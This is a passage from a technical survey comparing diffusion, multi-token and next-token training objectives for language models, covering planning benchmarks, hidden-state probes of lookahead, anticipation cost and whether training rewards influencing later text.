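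The learning curves support this. The diffusion network's accuracy rose in one jump. The next-token network's accuracy rose at the same point in training, plateaued, and rose again much later. This suggests that both networks learned single lookups at the first jump, which was enough for the diffusion network, but that the next-token network still had to learn to chain the lookups together before writing the first step.

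The internal states differed as this account predicts. While the next-token network processed the edges, its states in many layers grouped nodes by their distance from the centre. The diffusion network's states contained much less of this information, so the next-token network seems to have represented the route better.

Writing backwards from the goal is still a useful form of planning, but it needs an ending that is easier to settle than the beginning, or some easy point in between. Another of Trainin and colleagues' puzzles had misleading branches at both ends, but one node in the middle of the correct path was already known. The diffusion network started from that node and worked outwards in both directions. The researchers haven't tested a puzzle with no easy starting point, and they say it's unclear whether diffusion would keep its advantage there.

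A next-token model can get some of the same benefit by writing notes before its answer. If it writes F, E, D in its notes, it can then read off the correct first step.

### Full-size models on planning benchmarks

Trainin and colleagues also compared released models without training them on the tasks. They tested two diffusion models, DiffusionGemma (26 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion), and three next-token models, Gemma 4 (26 billion), Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. The tasks were 1,600 trip-planning problems, 2,976 Countdown puzzles and 100 Sudoku puzzles.

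The diffusion models did better than the next-token models on Countdown and Sudoku, and DiffusionGemma was the strongest model overall. On trip planning, which requires a day-by-day route through up to ten cities, Dream was about level with the next-token models and DiffusionGemma was far behind. Trainin and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma's answers were often in a format the scoring program couldn't read, so its low score may be a poor measure of its planning.

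Two of the comparisons are closer than the rest because DiffusionGemma was built from Gemma 4 and Dream from Qwen2.5. But each diffusion model had further training after the switch, so its score reflects more than the change of objective. Trainin and colleagues therefore treat these results as supporting evidence and don't claim that diffusion caused the difference.

The Sudoku result also doesn't seem to extend to full-size puzzles. Dream had a limit of 24 output tokens, which suggests the grids were small. Google's *DiffusionGemma* developer guide reports that the model solves about 0 per cent of ordinary 81-cell puzzles before it is fine-tuned on Sudoku. In one of the guide's examples, the original model hadn't solved a puzzle after 48 steps, while a fine-tuned version solved it in 12.

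### Choosing which blank to fill

Kim and colleagues studied the same freedom to generate tokens in any order a year earlier, starting with how it makes training harder. For example, a text might list random colours for some points and then state, for various pairs, whether their colours differ. A model reading from left to right can't predict the colours, but it can work out every comparison from them. If masking hides the colours and leaves the comparisons, the model has to find colours that fit all the comparisons at once. Kim and colleagues show that, at some masking rates, no efficient algorithm can solve a large share of such problems, assuming a standard conjecture from statistical physics.

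Kim and colleagues found that ordinary text also favours left-to-right order, though less strongly. Transformers they trained to predict web text in a fixed random order had a higher loss than ordinary next-token models, and the gap was smaller for orders closer to left-to-right. A masked diffusion model showed the same preference, with a loss of 3.171 from left to right, 3.212 in a partly shuffled order and 3.245 in a random one.

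Diffusion training can get more out of limited text because each pass hides different tokens and so gives the model new problems. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared diffusion and autoregressive objectives on otherwise matched transformers and found that diffusion does better when training has to repeat a limited amount of data. As with multi-token prediction, this gain needn't involve more lookahead.

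At generation time, the model can avoid many of the hard problems if it fills the blanks in a good order. Kim and colleagues used the same trained network on logic puzzles to compare three rules for choosing the next blank. The first rule chooses at random, the second chooses the blank whose most likely value has the highest probability, and the third chooses the blank with the largest gap in probability between its two most likely values.

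The third rule avoids filling cells where the model only seems certain. Suppose the model gives one Sudoku cell a 50 per cent chance of being 1 and a 49 per cent chance of being 3, and gives another a 45 per cent chance of being 7 and no more than a 10 per cent chance of being any other digit. The second rule would fill the first cell, even though the choice is nearly a coin toss, while the third would fill the other.

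The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. In Zebra puzzles, the solver works out from clues who owns what. The harder Sudoku puzzles need strategies that don't appear in the training set.

| Model and order | Sudoku | Harder Sudoku | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, no help with order | 9.73 | – | 80.31 |
| Next-token, trained on a good order | 87.18 | 32.57 | 91.17 |
| Diffusion, random order | 6.88 | 3.62 | 76.9 |
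| Diffusion, highest probability | 18.51 | 9.44 | 98.5 |
| Diffusion, largest gap | 89.49 | 49.88 | 98.3 |

The diffusion models were also smaller, with 6 million parameters for Sudoku and 19 million for Zebra, compared with 42 million for the next-token models.

On ordinary Sudoku, changing only the rule for choosing the next cell raised the diffusion model's score from 6.88 to 89.49 per cent. Without a good order, it did slightly worse than the next-token model. The next-token model scored almost as high as the best diffusion result once its training data included a good order for each puzzle. So masked training teaches the network to answer from any set of filled cells, and its probabilities then indicate which cell to fill next, but the training alone doesn't make the network much better at guessing a difficult cell. Results on harder puzzles suggest that choosing the order this way also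 transfers better than imitating a given order.

### Does flexible order limit reasoning?

A Sudoku program can fill in the easiest cell first without harming the result, because every correct order leads to the same grid. But a written solution to a math problem can take several routes, and its early sentences determine which one it follows.

Ni and colleagues tested three diffusion models on mathematics and code. The models generated tokens in flexible order in blocks of 32, and then in strict left-to-right order. The table gives the results for LLaDA, including those for a fully random order.

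| Measure and order | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, flexible | 78.6 | 30.4 | 40.7 | 40.5 |
| Pass@1, left to right | 78.0 | 27.9 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| Pass@1, random | 43.3 | 14.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| Pass@128, flexible | 97.0 | 71.4 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| Pass@128, left to right | 99.0 | 75.6 | 78.7 | 83.0 |
| Pass@128, random | 97.5 | 70.6 | 71.8 | 64.9 |

Flexible order was better on all four benchmarks with one attempt, but left-to-right order was better on all four with 128 attempts, including by 16 points on HumanEval. The flexible attempts were evidently less varied. Even with 1,024 attempts, 21.3 per cent of the HumanEval problems were solved only in left-to-right order, and 0.6 per cent only in flexible order. Larger blocks, which allow more freedom in the order of generation, consistently lowered the chance of finding a solution in 8, 32 or 128 attempts.

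Ni and colleagues attribute this to the words the model postpones. In flexible order, it often skips words like "Therefore" and "Since", where an argument could go in several directions, and fills in easier words after them first. When it returns to the skipped word, the later text already determines what it must be. In left-to-right order, the model has to choose the word before writing what follows, so repeated attempts explore more lines of argument. The measured uncertainty at these words was indeed much lower in flexible order. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, helped flexible order but didn't bring it level with left-to-right order.

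The same freedom helped on path-star graphs, where the question names the goal and the model can safely write it first. A maths question doesn't give the answer, so a model that fills in later words before working out what leads to them may commit to a conclusion too early. Ni and colleagues haven't shown that postponing these words causes the loss of variety, but their results are consistent with that explanation.

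The title of *The Flexibility Trap* slightly overstates the problem for ordinary use, where one good answer is usually enough. Variety matters more in reinforcement learning, because training can only reinforce a correct solution that the model has found. When Ni and colleagues trained LLaDA with left-to-right attempts, its GSM8K score rose from 78.6 to 89.1 per cent. Training in a fixed random order raised it only to 82.2. Under similar conditions, they also ran three methods designed to keep the flexible order, which scored between 83.8 and 86.9.

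The left-to-right restriction applied only during training. In the final test, the model wrote in flexible order within blocks and could still fill several blanks at once. Even when a flexible order is a poor way to search for a good answer, it may therefore be convenient for writing one.

### A diffusion planner or a diffusion writer?

If diffusion models plan well but write less fluently, a diffusion model could make the plan and a next-token model could write the answer. Berrayana, Heakl and colleagues (2025) tested this division of labour and its reverse in *Planner and Executor*, using several pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters.

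The planner passed its plan to the writer in two ways. In the simpler method, the planner wrote the plan as text, and the writer received it along with the question. In the other, a small trained network called the projector converted the diffusion planner's hidden states into inputs for the next-token writer, without turning the plan into text. The table shows results for LLaDA-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. DART is a set of mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty, and AIME is a school mathematics competition.

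| Setup | DART-1 | DART-3 | DART-5 | AIME | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA alone | 80.0 | 41.0 | 15.0 | 1.5 | 59.0 |
| Llama alone | 44.5 | 28.0 | 36.5 | 3.5 | 54.0 |
| Llama plans, LLaDA writes (text) | 73.0 | 44.0 | 25.0 | 1.0 | 52.0 |
| LLaDA plans, Llama writes (text) | 53.5 | 35.5 | 27.0 | 0.0 | 52.5 |
| LLaDA plans, Llama writes (hidden states, 64 tokens) | 78.5 | 57.0 | 54.0 | 12.5 | 52.0 |

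When plans were written as text, the next-token model was usually the better planner, although the diffusion model was slightly better on DART-5. When the diffusion model did the planning, Berrayana and colleagues traced most of the errors to its plans, which they suspect were too incoherent to follow.

Passing hidden states gave much better results on the harder problems. But the projector was trained on 35,000 examples from ARC and DART with the correct answers as targets, so some of the DART gain may come from this extra training. The AIME gain is more convincing because the training set contained no AIME problems. Training a similar projector on the hidden states of a next-token planner would be a useful control.

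The hidden states also probably didn't contain a plan in the usual sense. Llama wrote only about five tokens on the DART problems, hardly more than the answer, so LLaDA may already have computed most of the answer, with Llama only converting it to text. Longer plans weren't reliably better, and the MMLU score fell to 15.5 per cent with a 256-token plan.

In *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, St Sauver (2026) tested the other arrangement with a much stronger planner. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem, without seeing the correct answer, and LLaDA-8B wrote the solution. The plan is part of the prompt, so every blank can attend to it from the first step. For comparison, St Sauver gave the same plans to a next-token model, LLaMA 3.1 8B.

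| Benchmark | LLaDA, no plan | LLaDA, with plan | LLaMA, no plan | LLaMA, with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6 | 87.2 | 82.0 | 87.7 |
| MATH500 | 35.8 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 49.6 |
| HumanEval | 37.2 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 47.0 |
| Countdown | 19.1 | 31.2 | 19.1 | 31.2 |

When given an outside plan, LLaDA gained about twice as much as LLaMA on GSM8K and nearly ten times as much on HumanEval. St Sauver explains that a next-token model builds its argument one step at a time, while a diffusion model has to coordinate distant parts of an answer when most of it is still blank. A plan gives the model a fixed reference for keeping those parts consistent. If diffusion models already planned their answers well, an outside plan should have helped them less.

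Plans with the wrong strategy lowered LLaDA's score by 16.3 points, while plans with wrong numbers lowered it by only 1.1, so LLaDA evidently followed the strategy. Doubling the number of steps without a plan raised the score by 3.7 points, much less than adding a plan did. The plans hardly helped with Sudoku, where the difficulty is keeping track of the grid.

The planner's quality mattered a great deal. Plans from small Llama models lowered LLaDA's score by 1.6 to 6.8 points, and LLaDA's own plans made almost no difference. This may explain why Berrayana and colleagues, who used small planners, often saw little benefit. It also means that part of the gain in St Sauver's experiment came from the help of a far more capable model.

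The evidence that plans help diffusion models in particular is weaker. On MATH500, the next-token model gained slightly more than the diffusion model. The Countdown scores are identical for both models, with and without plans, which would be a surprising coincidence and deserves checking. The work is also by a single researcher and covers only one diffusion model.

### Diffusion models in use

Diffusion models have grown since LLaDA. The survey put the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA about level with LLaMA-3 8B on 15 standard tasks, but *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA still trailed Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. It also introduces iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter successor trained from scratch, which on average outperforms both LLaDA and Dream. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters. St Sauver also lists Mercury and Google's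 Gemini Diffusion, and notes that commercial diffusion models already generate more than 1,000 tokens per second.

DiffusionGemma, announced in June 2026 (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026, *DiffusionGemma*), gives the clearest comparison with a current next-token model. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes how Google made it by fine-tuning Gemma 4 with less than a tenth of the tokens used to train Gemma 4. The first stage taught it to restore text with two-way attention. The second stage combined reinforcement learning with training to write in fewer steps.

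Unlike LLaDA, DiffusionGemma starts each block with 256 random tokens instead of blanks, and it can replace any of them several times before the block is finished. A standard masked model keeps a token once it has filled it in. This difference could matter for planning because DiffusionGemma can correct an early mistake, though only within the current block.

DiffusionGemma's main advantage so far is speed. Thakoor reports an average of about 20 tokens per pass through the network and roughly 1,500 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 processor. The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise* reports that, in Google's own tests, DiffusionGemma was more than three times as fast as the Gemma 4 model of the same size but scored lower on every measure of quality, including competition mathematics, programming and science questions.

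On two of these tests, GPQA Diamond for science and LiveCodeBench for programming, DiffusionGemma averaged roughly 71 per cent, compared with 75 to 83 per cent for three Gemma 4 models. A general gain in planning should have helped on the programming problems at least. The difference can't be attributed to diffusion alone, because the fine-tuning was short and its second stage was also designed to improve speed. Thakoor adds that DiffusionGemma can still write one token at a time with only a small loss of quality, so a future system could switch between the two methods.

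## Do the new objectives lengthen the horizon inside the model?

A benchmark score can rise without any change in how far ahead a model looks, so some researchers directly compare the hidden states of models that differ mainly in their training objective. The next-token models in these comparisons already contain some information about later tokens, and *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) also reports a lot of such information in ordinary language models.

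The two most detailed comparisons give different impressions. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon depends much more on the task than on the objective. *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) found that multi-token training makes later tokens easier to read from a hidden state, but usually makes next-token prediction somewhat worse.

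### Turning hidden states into codes

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used transformers with 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state. When such a model reads 16 tokens, its first 11 layers produce 135,168 numbers. Relating that many numbers directly to the model's later states would take far too much data, so the researchers compress them first:

1. They run a trained model on many prompts. They collect the hidden states that it computes while reading each prompt, and the final-layer state from which it later chooses each token of its answer.
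2. They train a second network to replace each collection of states with one code from a fixed list, and to reconstruct the states from that code as well as it can. The list has 256 codes for the prompt and 64 for a single later state.
3. They count how often each prompt code $a$ occurs together with each later code $b$, and calculate the mutual information between the two.

The formula for the last step is

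$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

The result is zero if the prompt code doesn't help predict the later one. It would be 6 bits if the 64 later codes were equally common and the prompt code always determined which one occurred.

The compression network only learns to reconstruct hidden states, so it can't create a link between the prompt and a later token. A probe is riskier because it is trained on that link. Its score also depends on how predictable the target is. If the fifth token of every text is a comma, a probe will predict it perfectly from a state that contains no information about it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues checked their method on artificial data with a known amount of mutual information. The estimates from the codes ranked the cases correctly and came closer to the true values as the list of codes grew.

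They then divide each value by the largest value for any later position. The curve shows how information is spread over later tokens, but not how much there is in total. If they use each model's own maximum, as the formula suggests, doubling a model's information about every later token would not change its curve.

### The task matters more than the objective

The first task was an artificial grammar in which nested rules generate sequences of 16 to 67 symbols. The model read between 8 and 24 symbols and wrote the rest. The next-token model contained about a fifth as much information about the choice ten positions later as about the immediate choice. In a model trained to predict four tokens at once, the information declined in a similar way, but slightly more slowly over the first ten positions. It also declined quickly in a next-token model with more than 300 million parameters.

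The second task was finding a path through a graph. Each graph had a fixed start and goal, two correct routes, one or two decoys of the same length, and some side branches. The correct routes had two nodes between start and goal in the short version and four in the long version. For this task, the multi-token models predicted two tokens.

On short routes, the prompt states of both models contained more information about the second of the two nodes than about the first, which fits a strategy of working back from the goal. On long routes, both models' prompt states remained highly informative about all four nodes, with the information spread slightly more evenly after multi-token training. So a next-token model can prepare for tokens several places ahead when the task requires it.

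The accuracy scores make the small difference on long routes harder to interpret. The next-token model found a correct path 60 per cent of the time and the two-token model 85 per cent. A model that chose one of the three routes at random and followed it without mistakes would score about 67 per cent, so the next-token model may never have learned to choose between routes, while the two-token model evidently had. The method barely detected this difference, so it may be missing other changes too.

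Some of the insensitivity probably comes from the compression. For the short routes, it reduced an average of 591,360 numbers to one of 256 codes, and the reconstruction error was 75 per cent as large as the original. Compression this heavy could easily remove a little extra information about later tokens.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also tested whether the prompt states contain information about a correct route that the model doesn't take. They divided the information about this route by the information about a decoy, using only problems the model solved.

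| Training | Short routes, ratio | Short routes, accuracy | Long routes, ratio | Long routes, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Two-token | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the states contain more about the unused correct route than about the decoy. The ratio is higher for whichever model is more accurate, so the objective has no consistent effect. A model could produce these ratios without weighing up two routes. Both correct routes end at the goal and the decoys don't, so if a model encoded the goal's neighbours, as it would when starting to search backwards, its states would contain more about the unused route than about the decoy.

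Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied only a next-token model on natural text, so their results can't show what multi-token training changes there. In that model, the last layers and the most recent 16 tokens contained the most information about the next choice, though earlier tokens still contributed. Overall, they found "no consistent differences" between next-token and multi-token training.

In the path-star experiments of Trainin and colleagues, diffusion training even reduced this kind of information. The diffusion network's states remained grouped by node name until a deeper layer than a next-token network's states did.

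### Predicting the model's own later states

LightMTP introduces a new objective and presents a large comparison of older ones. Ordinary multi-token heads each have to produce probabilities for the whole vocabulary. To avoid that overhead, LightMTP's extra head predicts a hidden state that the model will compute a few tokens later.

Take the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". When the model has read as far as "Tower", the extra head might have to predict its state three tokens later, once it has read "Paris". For a distance of $k$ tokens in a text of $T$ tokens, the loss is

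$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}}=\frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{t=1}^{T-k}\Big[1-\cos\big(g(h_t),\ \mathrm{sg}[h^{(16)}_{t+k}]\big)\Big],$$

where $g$ is the extra head, $h_t$ is the model's final hidden state at position $t$, and $h^{(16)}_{t+k}$ is its state at layer 16 of 24, $k$ tokens later. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, and $\mathrm{sg}$ blocks gradients as before.

LightMTP-S predicts only the hidden state exactly $k$ tokens ahead, while LightMTP-C predicts all $k$ states up to that point. Either head adds at most 1 per cent to the parameter count and is removed after training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* also uses later hidden states as targets, but gives its small network the true tokens in between. LightMTP's head does not receive those tokens, so training puts more pressure on the current state to encode what comes next.

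Czinczoll and colleagues trained models with 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters on about 9 to 11 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared LightMTP with next-token training and four other designs:

- Parallel heads that each contain a transformer layer, as in the main design of Gloeckle and colleagues.
- Parallel linear heads, which have no attention and apply a single matrix to the final hidden state.
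- DeepSeek-style sequential modules.
- The learned summary of later text from Mahajan and colleagues.

Designs with larger heads were trained on more text, up to 20.7 per cent more for the linear heads. Czinczoll and colleagues ran next-token training with five random seeds and the other methods with three.

### What the probes found

To measure the horizon, they froze each model and trained linear probes to predict the tokens 1 to 20 places ahead from the final hidden state. They tested every model at the same positions in the same unseen text. This avoids the comma problem, because a token that is easy to guess is equally easy for every model's probe.

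Multi-token training generally improved predictions for tokens two or more places ahead, but made next-token predictions worse. The linear heads gave the largest improvement from two to five places ahead. Their advantage then shrank, and from twelve places on, their probes did worse than those of the next-token model. These heads had trained the model to predict four tokens, so they mostly added information within or just beyond that window. They evidently didn't train the model to look further ahead in general.

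The type of head also affects how much a linear probe can find. A linear head can only use information that a single matrix can extract from the hidden state, which is what the probe measures. A head with its own transformer layer can process the hidden state further, so the trunk doesn't need to make as much information linearly extractable. Probe scores may therefore understate what models with such heads have learned.

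Applying the loss at more layers, as well as using targets further ahead, can make future tokens easier to predict from a model's intermediate states. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) compares Llama 3.2 1B with a version fine-tuned to predict only the next token, but from its early layers as well as its last. The fine-tuned version's intermediate states were better at predicting the next three tokens, except for the third token on HumanEval+.

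### Anticipation cost

Czinczoll and colleagues combine the gain and the loss in one number, the anticipation cost:

$$\text{anticipation cost}=\frac{\text{increase in next-token loss}}{\text{gain in accuracy on later tokens}}.$$

Anticipation cost is the increase in next-token loss, in bits per byte of text, divided by the total gain in probe accuracy, in percentage points, for tokens up to ten places ahead. For example, if a method raises the loss by 0.01 bits per byte and the accuracy gains add up to 5 percentage points, its anticipation cost is 0.002 bits per byte for each point.

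The anticipation cost measures a departure from prediction myopia. A model with complete prediction myopia would never make its next-token prediction worse to improve a later one. Multi-token training rewards that trade-off, and the anticipation cost is how much worse the next-token prediction becomes. Wu and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in an ordinary GPT-2 and found very little.

The clearest example of a trade-off comes from Czinczoll and colleagues, who added a term to the training objective of some LightMTP models to make the hidden states at different positions less alike. Probes then predicted later tokens better, but the models predicted the next token worse. Because the model size and main objective stayed the same, this looks more like a real trade-off than a difference between two separate designs would.

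Four versions of LightMTP had the lowest anticipation costs, followed by the linear heads. The learned summary and the DeepSeek-style modules had anticipation costs about a hundred times that of the best LightMTP version, but for different reasons. The DeepSeek-style modules did a lot of damage to next-token prediction. The learned summary did hardly any, so its ratio must be high because it added very little readable information. A method with a low ratio does little damage relative to the information it adds, but it may not have lengthened the horizon by much.

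The numerator doesn't only measure how much next-token performance a model gives up to look ahead. Teoh found that much of the correction from multi-token heads is noise, which could harm next-token prediction without teaching the model anything about later tokens. A numerator of zero doesn't prove that a model is myopic either, since the model may have had enough spare capacity to look ahead without getting worse at next-token prediction.

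The table shows the models' results on general tests and Countdown. Perplexity is measured per byte on unseen web text, and lower is better. CORE is an average over 22 benchmarks. The first three columns use a four-token window, and the Countdown column gives each method's best result across the window sizes tried.

| Training | Perplexity | LAMBADA (%) | CORE (%) | Countdown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
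| Next-token | 1.683 | 43.59 | 40.43 | 46.4 |
| Parallel heads with a transformer layer | 1.712 | 42.14 | 39.31 | 58.1 |
| Parallel linear heads | 1.698 | 42.84 | 39.89 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-style modules | 1.762 | 35.68 | 35.81 | 55.4 |
| Learned summary | 1.685 | 44.43 | 40.25 | 34.9 |
| LightMTP-C | 1.683 | 43.22 | 40.30 | 56.1 |
| LightMTP-S | 1.684 | 43.31 | 40.13 | 56.7 |

All three older multi-token designs did worse than next-token training on every general test, even though they trained on more text. For the two kinds of parallel heads, perplexity increased by much more than it varies between seeds, but CORE scores differed by only about as much as they vary between seeds.

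The result for the DeepSeek-style modules is weak evidence about DeepSeek's own recipe. Czinczoll and colleagues used three modules and gave their losses full weight, while DeepSeek-V3 used one with a much lower weight. The results also varied a lot between seeds, so at least one training run may have gone badly.

### Keeping the target within reach

The Countdown task gives some evidence about behaviour. The model has to combine four numbers in three equations to reach a target between 10 and 100. Models were trained on 500,000 problems and tested on targets absent from them. The model trained on next-token prediction solved 46.4 per cent of the test problems, while the model trained using parallel linear heads with a window of eight tokens solved 58.9 per cent.

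Wider windows generally helped. The linear heads solved 55.8 per cent of the problems with a window of four, and LightMTP-S's score rose from 50.6 per cent at a distance of one token to 56.7 per cent at eight. Whole numbers are single tokens in this test, so an equation such as 97 − 40 = 57 takes about five tokens, and a window of eight reaches into the next one.

These gains are much larger than Huang and colleagues found on their own version of Countdown, where predicting seven tokens instead of one added less than five points. They used twice as many training problems, and their next-token model started from a higher score. The new tests also put eight pause tokens between the problem and the solution, which gave the models extra computation before they answered. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

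Czinczoll and colleagues also checked whether the target was still reachable after each equation. Throughout the solution, LightMTP, the parallel heads and the DeepSeek-style modules kept the target reachable more often than next-token training did. The learned summary did so only early in the solution.

This is better evidence of lookahead than the final score, because a model could raise its score just by making fewer arithmetic mistakes. It still doesn't prove that the model worked out the later equations in advance, since a rule of thumb such as "move closer to the target" could also keep more problems solvable.

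The probes and the Countdown scores may also come from models of different sizes. Czinczoll and colleagues probed their 24-layer model, but the extra head they describe for LightMTP-S on Countdown has 1.2 million parameters, which matches their 12-layer model.

The results on code are less clear. Czinczoll and colleagues trained another set of models on a mixture containing 10 per cent Python, then fine-tuned them on MBPP. With ten attempts per problem, LightMTP-C solved 23.3 per cent of the problems, while the next-token model solved 15.2 per cent. Without the fine-tuning, the scores were closer, at 9.6 and 8.5 per cent.

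Errors in names, syntax, indentation or imports accounted for 13.8 per cent of the next-token model's failed programs and 10.9 per cent of those from each LightMTP version. One next-token program used `math.sqrt` without importing `math`, a mistake that foresight should prevent. Another defined `divisor` and then wrote `dividor`, a mistake the model could have avoided just by looking back. The totals combine both kinds of mistake, and the next-token figure varied by 5.5 points between seeds, so the lower LightMTP figure is weak evidence of lookahead.

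### Shortcuts between states with the same future

Training on later tokens can also make a model worse at predicting the next one. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows how, using an example with five places and two routes, A–C–E and B–D–E. Next-token training teaches the model that A leads to C. Two-token training also teaches it that E comes two steps after A. Because both C and D lead to E, the update that makes E more likely strengthens both the real link from A to C and a false link from A to D.

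The same mechanism can be useful, because it makes states that lead to the same future more similar. Zhong and colleagues trained small transformers to find routes through graphs with 100 nodes. They compared hidden states that had different next moves but the same move two steps later. In next-token models on random graphs, the cosine similarity of these states was only 0.03 higher than that of random pairs. Two-token training increased the difference to 0.21.

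The effect depended on the training window. For states that shared a move four steps later, the difference was 0.04 with next-token training, 0.06 with two-token training and 0.17 with four-token training. This agrees with the probe results for the linear heads, where most of the extra information also lay close to the training window.

The models with longer windows were slightly more likely to choose an impossible move. With four-token training on random graphs, the probability of a legal next move fell from 99.5 to 98.5 per cent. At those rates, a model that sampled ten moves in a row would complete a legal route about 86 per cent of the time instead of 95. Zhong and colleagues call such errors structural hallucinations.

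Their measurements support only part of this explanation. The probability of the illegal shortcuts they tracked rose from 0.0027 to 0.0104 per cent, an increase less than a hundredth the size of the drop in legal moves. They suggest that many other shortcuts account for the rest. But multi-token training also worsened next-token prediction on web text, which involves no map, so some of the drop could be a more general loss of accuracy.

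Their remedy adds two losses. One pulls the extra head's prediction towards the hidden state that the model reaches after reading the true tokens in between, and the other pulls it towards the embedding of the target token. With four-token training on random graphs, these losses brought the probability of a legal move back to 99.0 per cent.

They also tested the models on taxi routes through Manhattan. In the table, a detour means the program sometimes replaced the model's preferred turn with another legal one. The last column is based on pairs of situations that differ in position or destination. A model accepts some continuations in only one of the two situations, and the column gives the percentage of these that are legal in only that situation according to the street map.

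| Training | Valid routes | Valid routes with detours | Position readable by a linear probe | Correct distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 99.3 | 69.2 | 92.6 | 35.7 |
| Four-token | 99.7 | 70.8 | 96.4 | 29.8 |
| Eight-token | 99.5 | 71.6 | 96.4 | 29.3 |
| Four-token with the remedy | 99.7 | 72.7 | 94.3 | 32.7 |
| Eight-token with the remedy | 99.8 | 73.3 | 96.7 | 28.5 |

Multi-token training made the current position easier for a probe to read and slightly improved the routes, but it made the models worse at telling different situations apart. The remedy partly reversed this with four-token training but not with eight-token training. A model can therefore score better on a probe while having a less accurate internal map, although here the confusion between situations didn't produce more invalid routes.

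### Why codes and probes can disagree

The codes summarise every hidden state from the prompt, whereas the probes read only the final state at one position. Suppose a next-token model stores the goal of a graph at an early position and looks it up when needed, while a multi-token model copies it into its latest state. The probe will find more information in the multi-token model, even though both models' prompt states contain the same amount overall.

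The prompt's uncompressed states, taken together, can hardly contain less information about the future than the prompt itself, because the early layers still represent its tokens. Training mostly changes which information is prominent and easy to use. The codes detect information about the future only if it is prominent enough to help reconstruct the states, and the probes detect it only if a linear function can extract it.

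The two studies also use different targets. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues relate the prompt to states from the model's own continuation, so a model that often continues in the same way could appear to look further ahead. Czinczoll and colleagues use tokens from real text, many of which no model could predict. Czinczoll and colleagues' main evidence also comes from web text, where Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not compare objectives. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Multi-token training can make tokens within its window easier to read from the model's states without greatly changing how information is distributed over a longer span.

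### Is the extra information used?

Neither method tests whether the model uses the information. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse but need separate evidence: that a model contains information about a possible future, that it computed that future before choosing, and that the information influenced its choice.

Sion's own experiments show how easily the first claim can be mistaken. They tested whether hidden states reveal the route that a model didn't choose. A probe could succeed at this by elimination, because identifying the chosen route can be enough to work out the other one. In the main test, the probe got both members of a pair right only 2 per cent of the time, compared with 19.5 per cent for a baseline that used just the text and the observed choice. This failure doesn't show that the information is absent, because a different probe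 might have found it.

Testing the third claim requires changing the hidden state and watching the output. Ma and Rui did this for rhymes in ordinary language models, first by copying states between runs and then by adding a steering vector. Both methods pointed to the same places in the network. But they didn't compare training objectives, and none of the studies that do compare them changed the hidden state.

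Countdown would be a good task for trying this. Researchers could copy the states at the pause tokens from a source problem into another problem with the same numbers but a different target. If the first equation then suited the source problem's target more often in a multi-token model than in a matched next-token model, the multi-token model would be relying more on what it had computed in advance.

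## Do the new objectives reward a model for influencing later text?

A model that works out the second equation of a Countdown solution before writing the first is looking ahead, but training rewards it for influencing later text only if its choice of words changes that text and training gives it credit for the change. We can largely determine whether both conditions hold by examining how each kind of training works, without running an experiment.

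A simple test is whether a different output at one point during training would have changed any later input, target or score. If not, the output had no effect on later text for training to reward.

### Training on fixed text

Under teacher forcing, a wrong prediction doesn't change any later input, target or score. Huang and colleagues point out that multi-token training also uses the true text as context, whatever the model predicted.

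| Training | What the model receives | What it predicts | Later effect of a different output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | The true earlier text | The next token | None |
| Multi-token, parallel heads | The true earlier text | The next few tokens | None |
| Multi-token, sequential modules | The true earlier text and the true tokens in between | The next few tokens | None |
| Teacherless | The question and dummy tokens | The whole answer | None |
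| Belief State Transformer | A true beginning and a true ending | The tokens at either edge of the gap | None |
| Masked diffusion | The true text with some tokens hidden | The hidden tokens | None |

The distance to the target makes no difference. A forecast for next month affects the weather no more than a forecast for tomorrow.

Standard masked diffusion training doesn't reward a model for influencing later text either, because every visible token comes from the document. The model's early choices become context for its later ones only when it generates text.

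### Sharing computation or steering the text

A model trained on fixed text can still give up some accuracy on the next token to predict later tokens better, which is easy to confuse with steering the text. Caspar Oesterheld separates the two with a toy model, in a comment on a post by janus (2023), *How LLMs are and are not myopic*. Each training example has an input $x$ and two things to predict, first $z_1$ and then $z_2$. A shared module $f$ processes the input, and two heads make the predictions:

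$$y=f(x),\qquad \hat z_1=g_1(y),\qquad \hat z_2=g_2(y,z_1).$$

The error on $z_1$ trains $f$ and $g_1$, and the error on $z_2$ trains $f$ and $g_2$. As in teacher forcing, the second head receives the true $z_1$ rather than the first head's prediction.

Both errors train $f$, so if $f$ is too small to compute everything useful to both heads, it has to trade accuracy on one prediction for accuracy on the other. When $z_1$ is easy to predict, $f$ will use most of its capacity for $z_2$. Wu and colleagues looked for this kind of trade-off in GPT-2.

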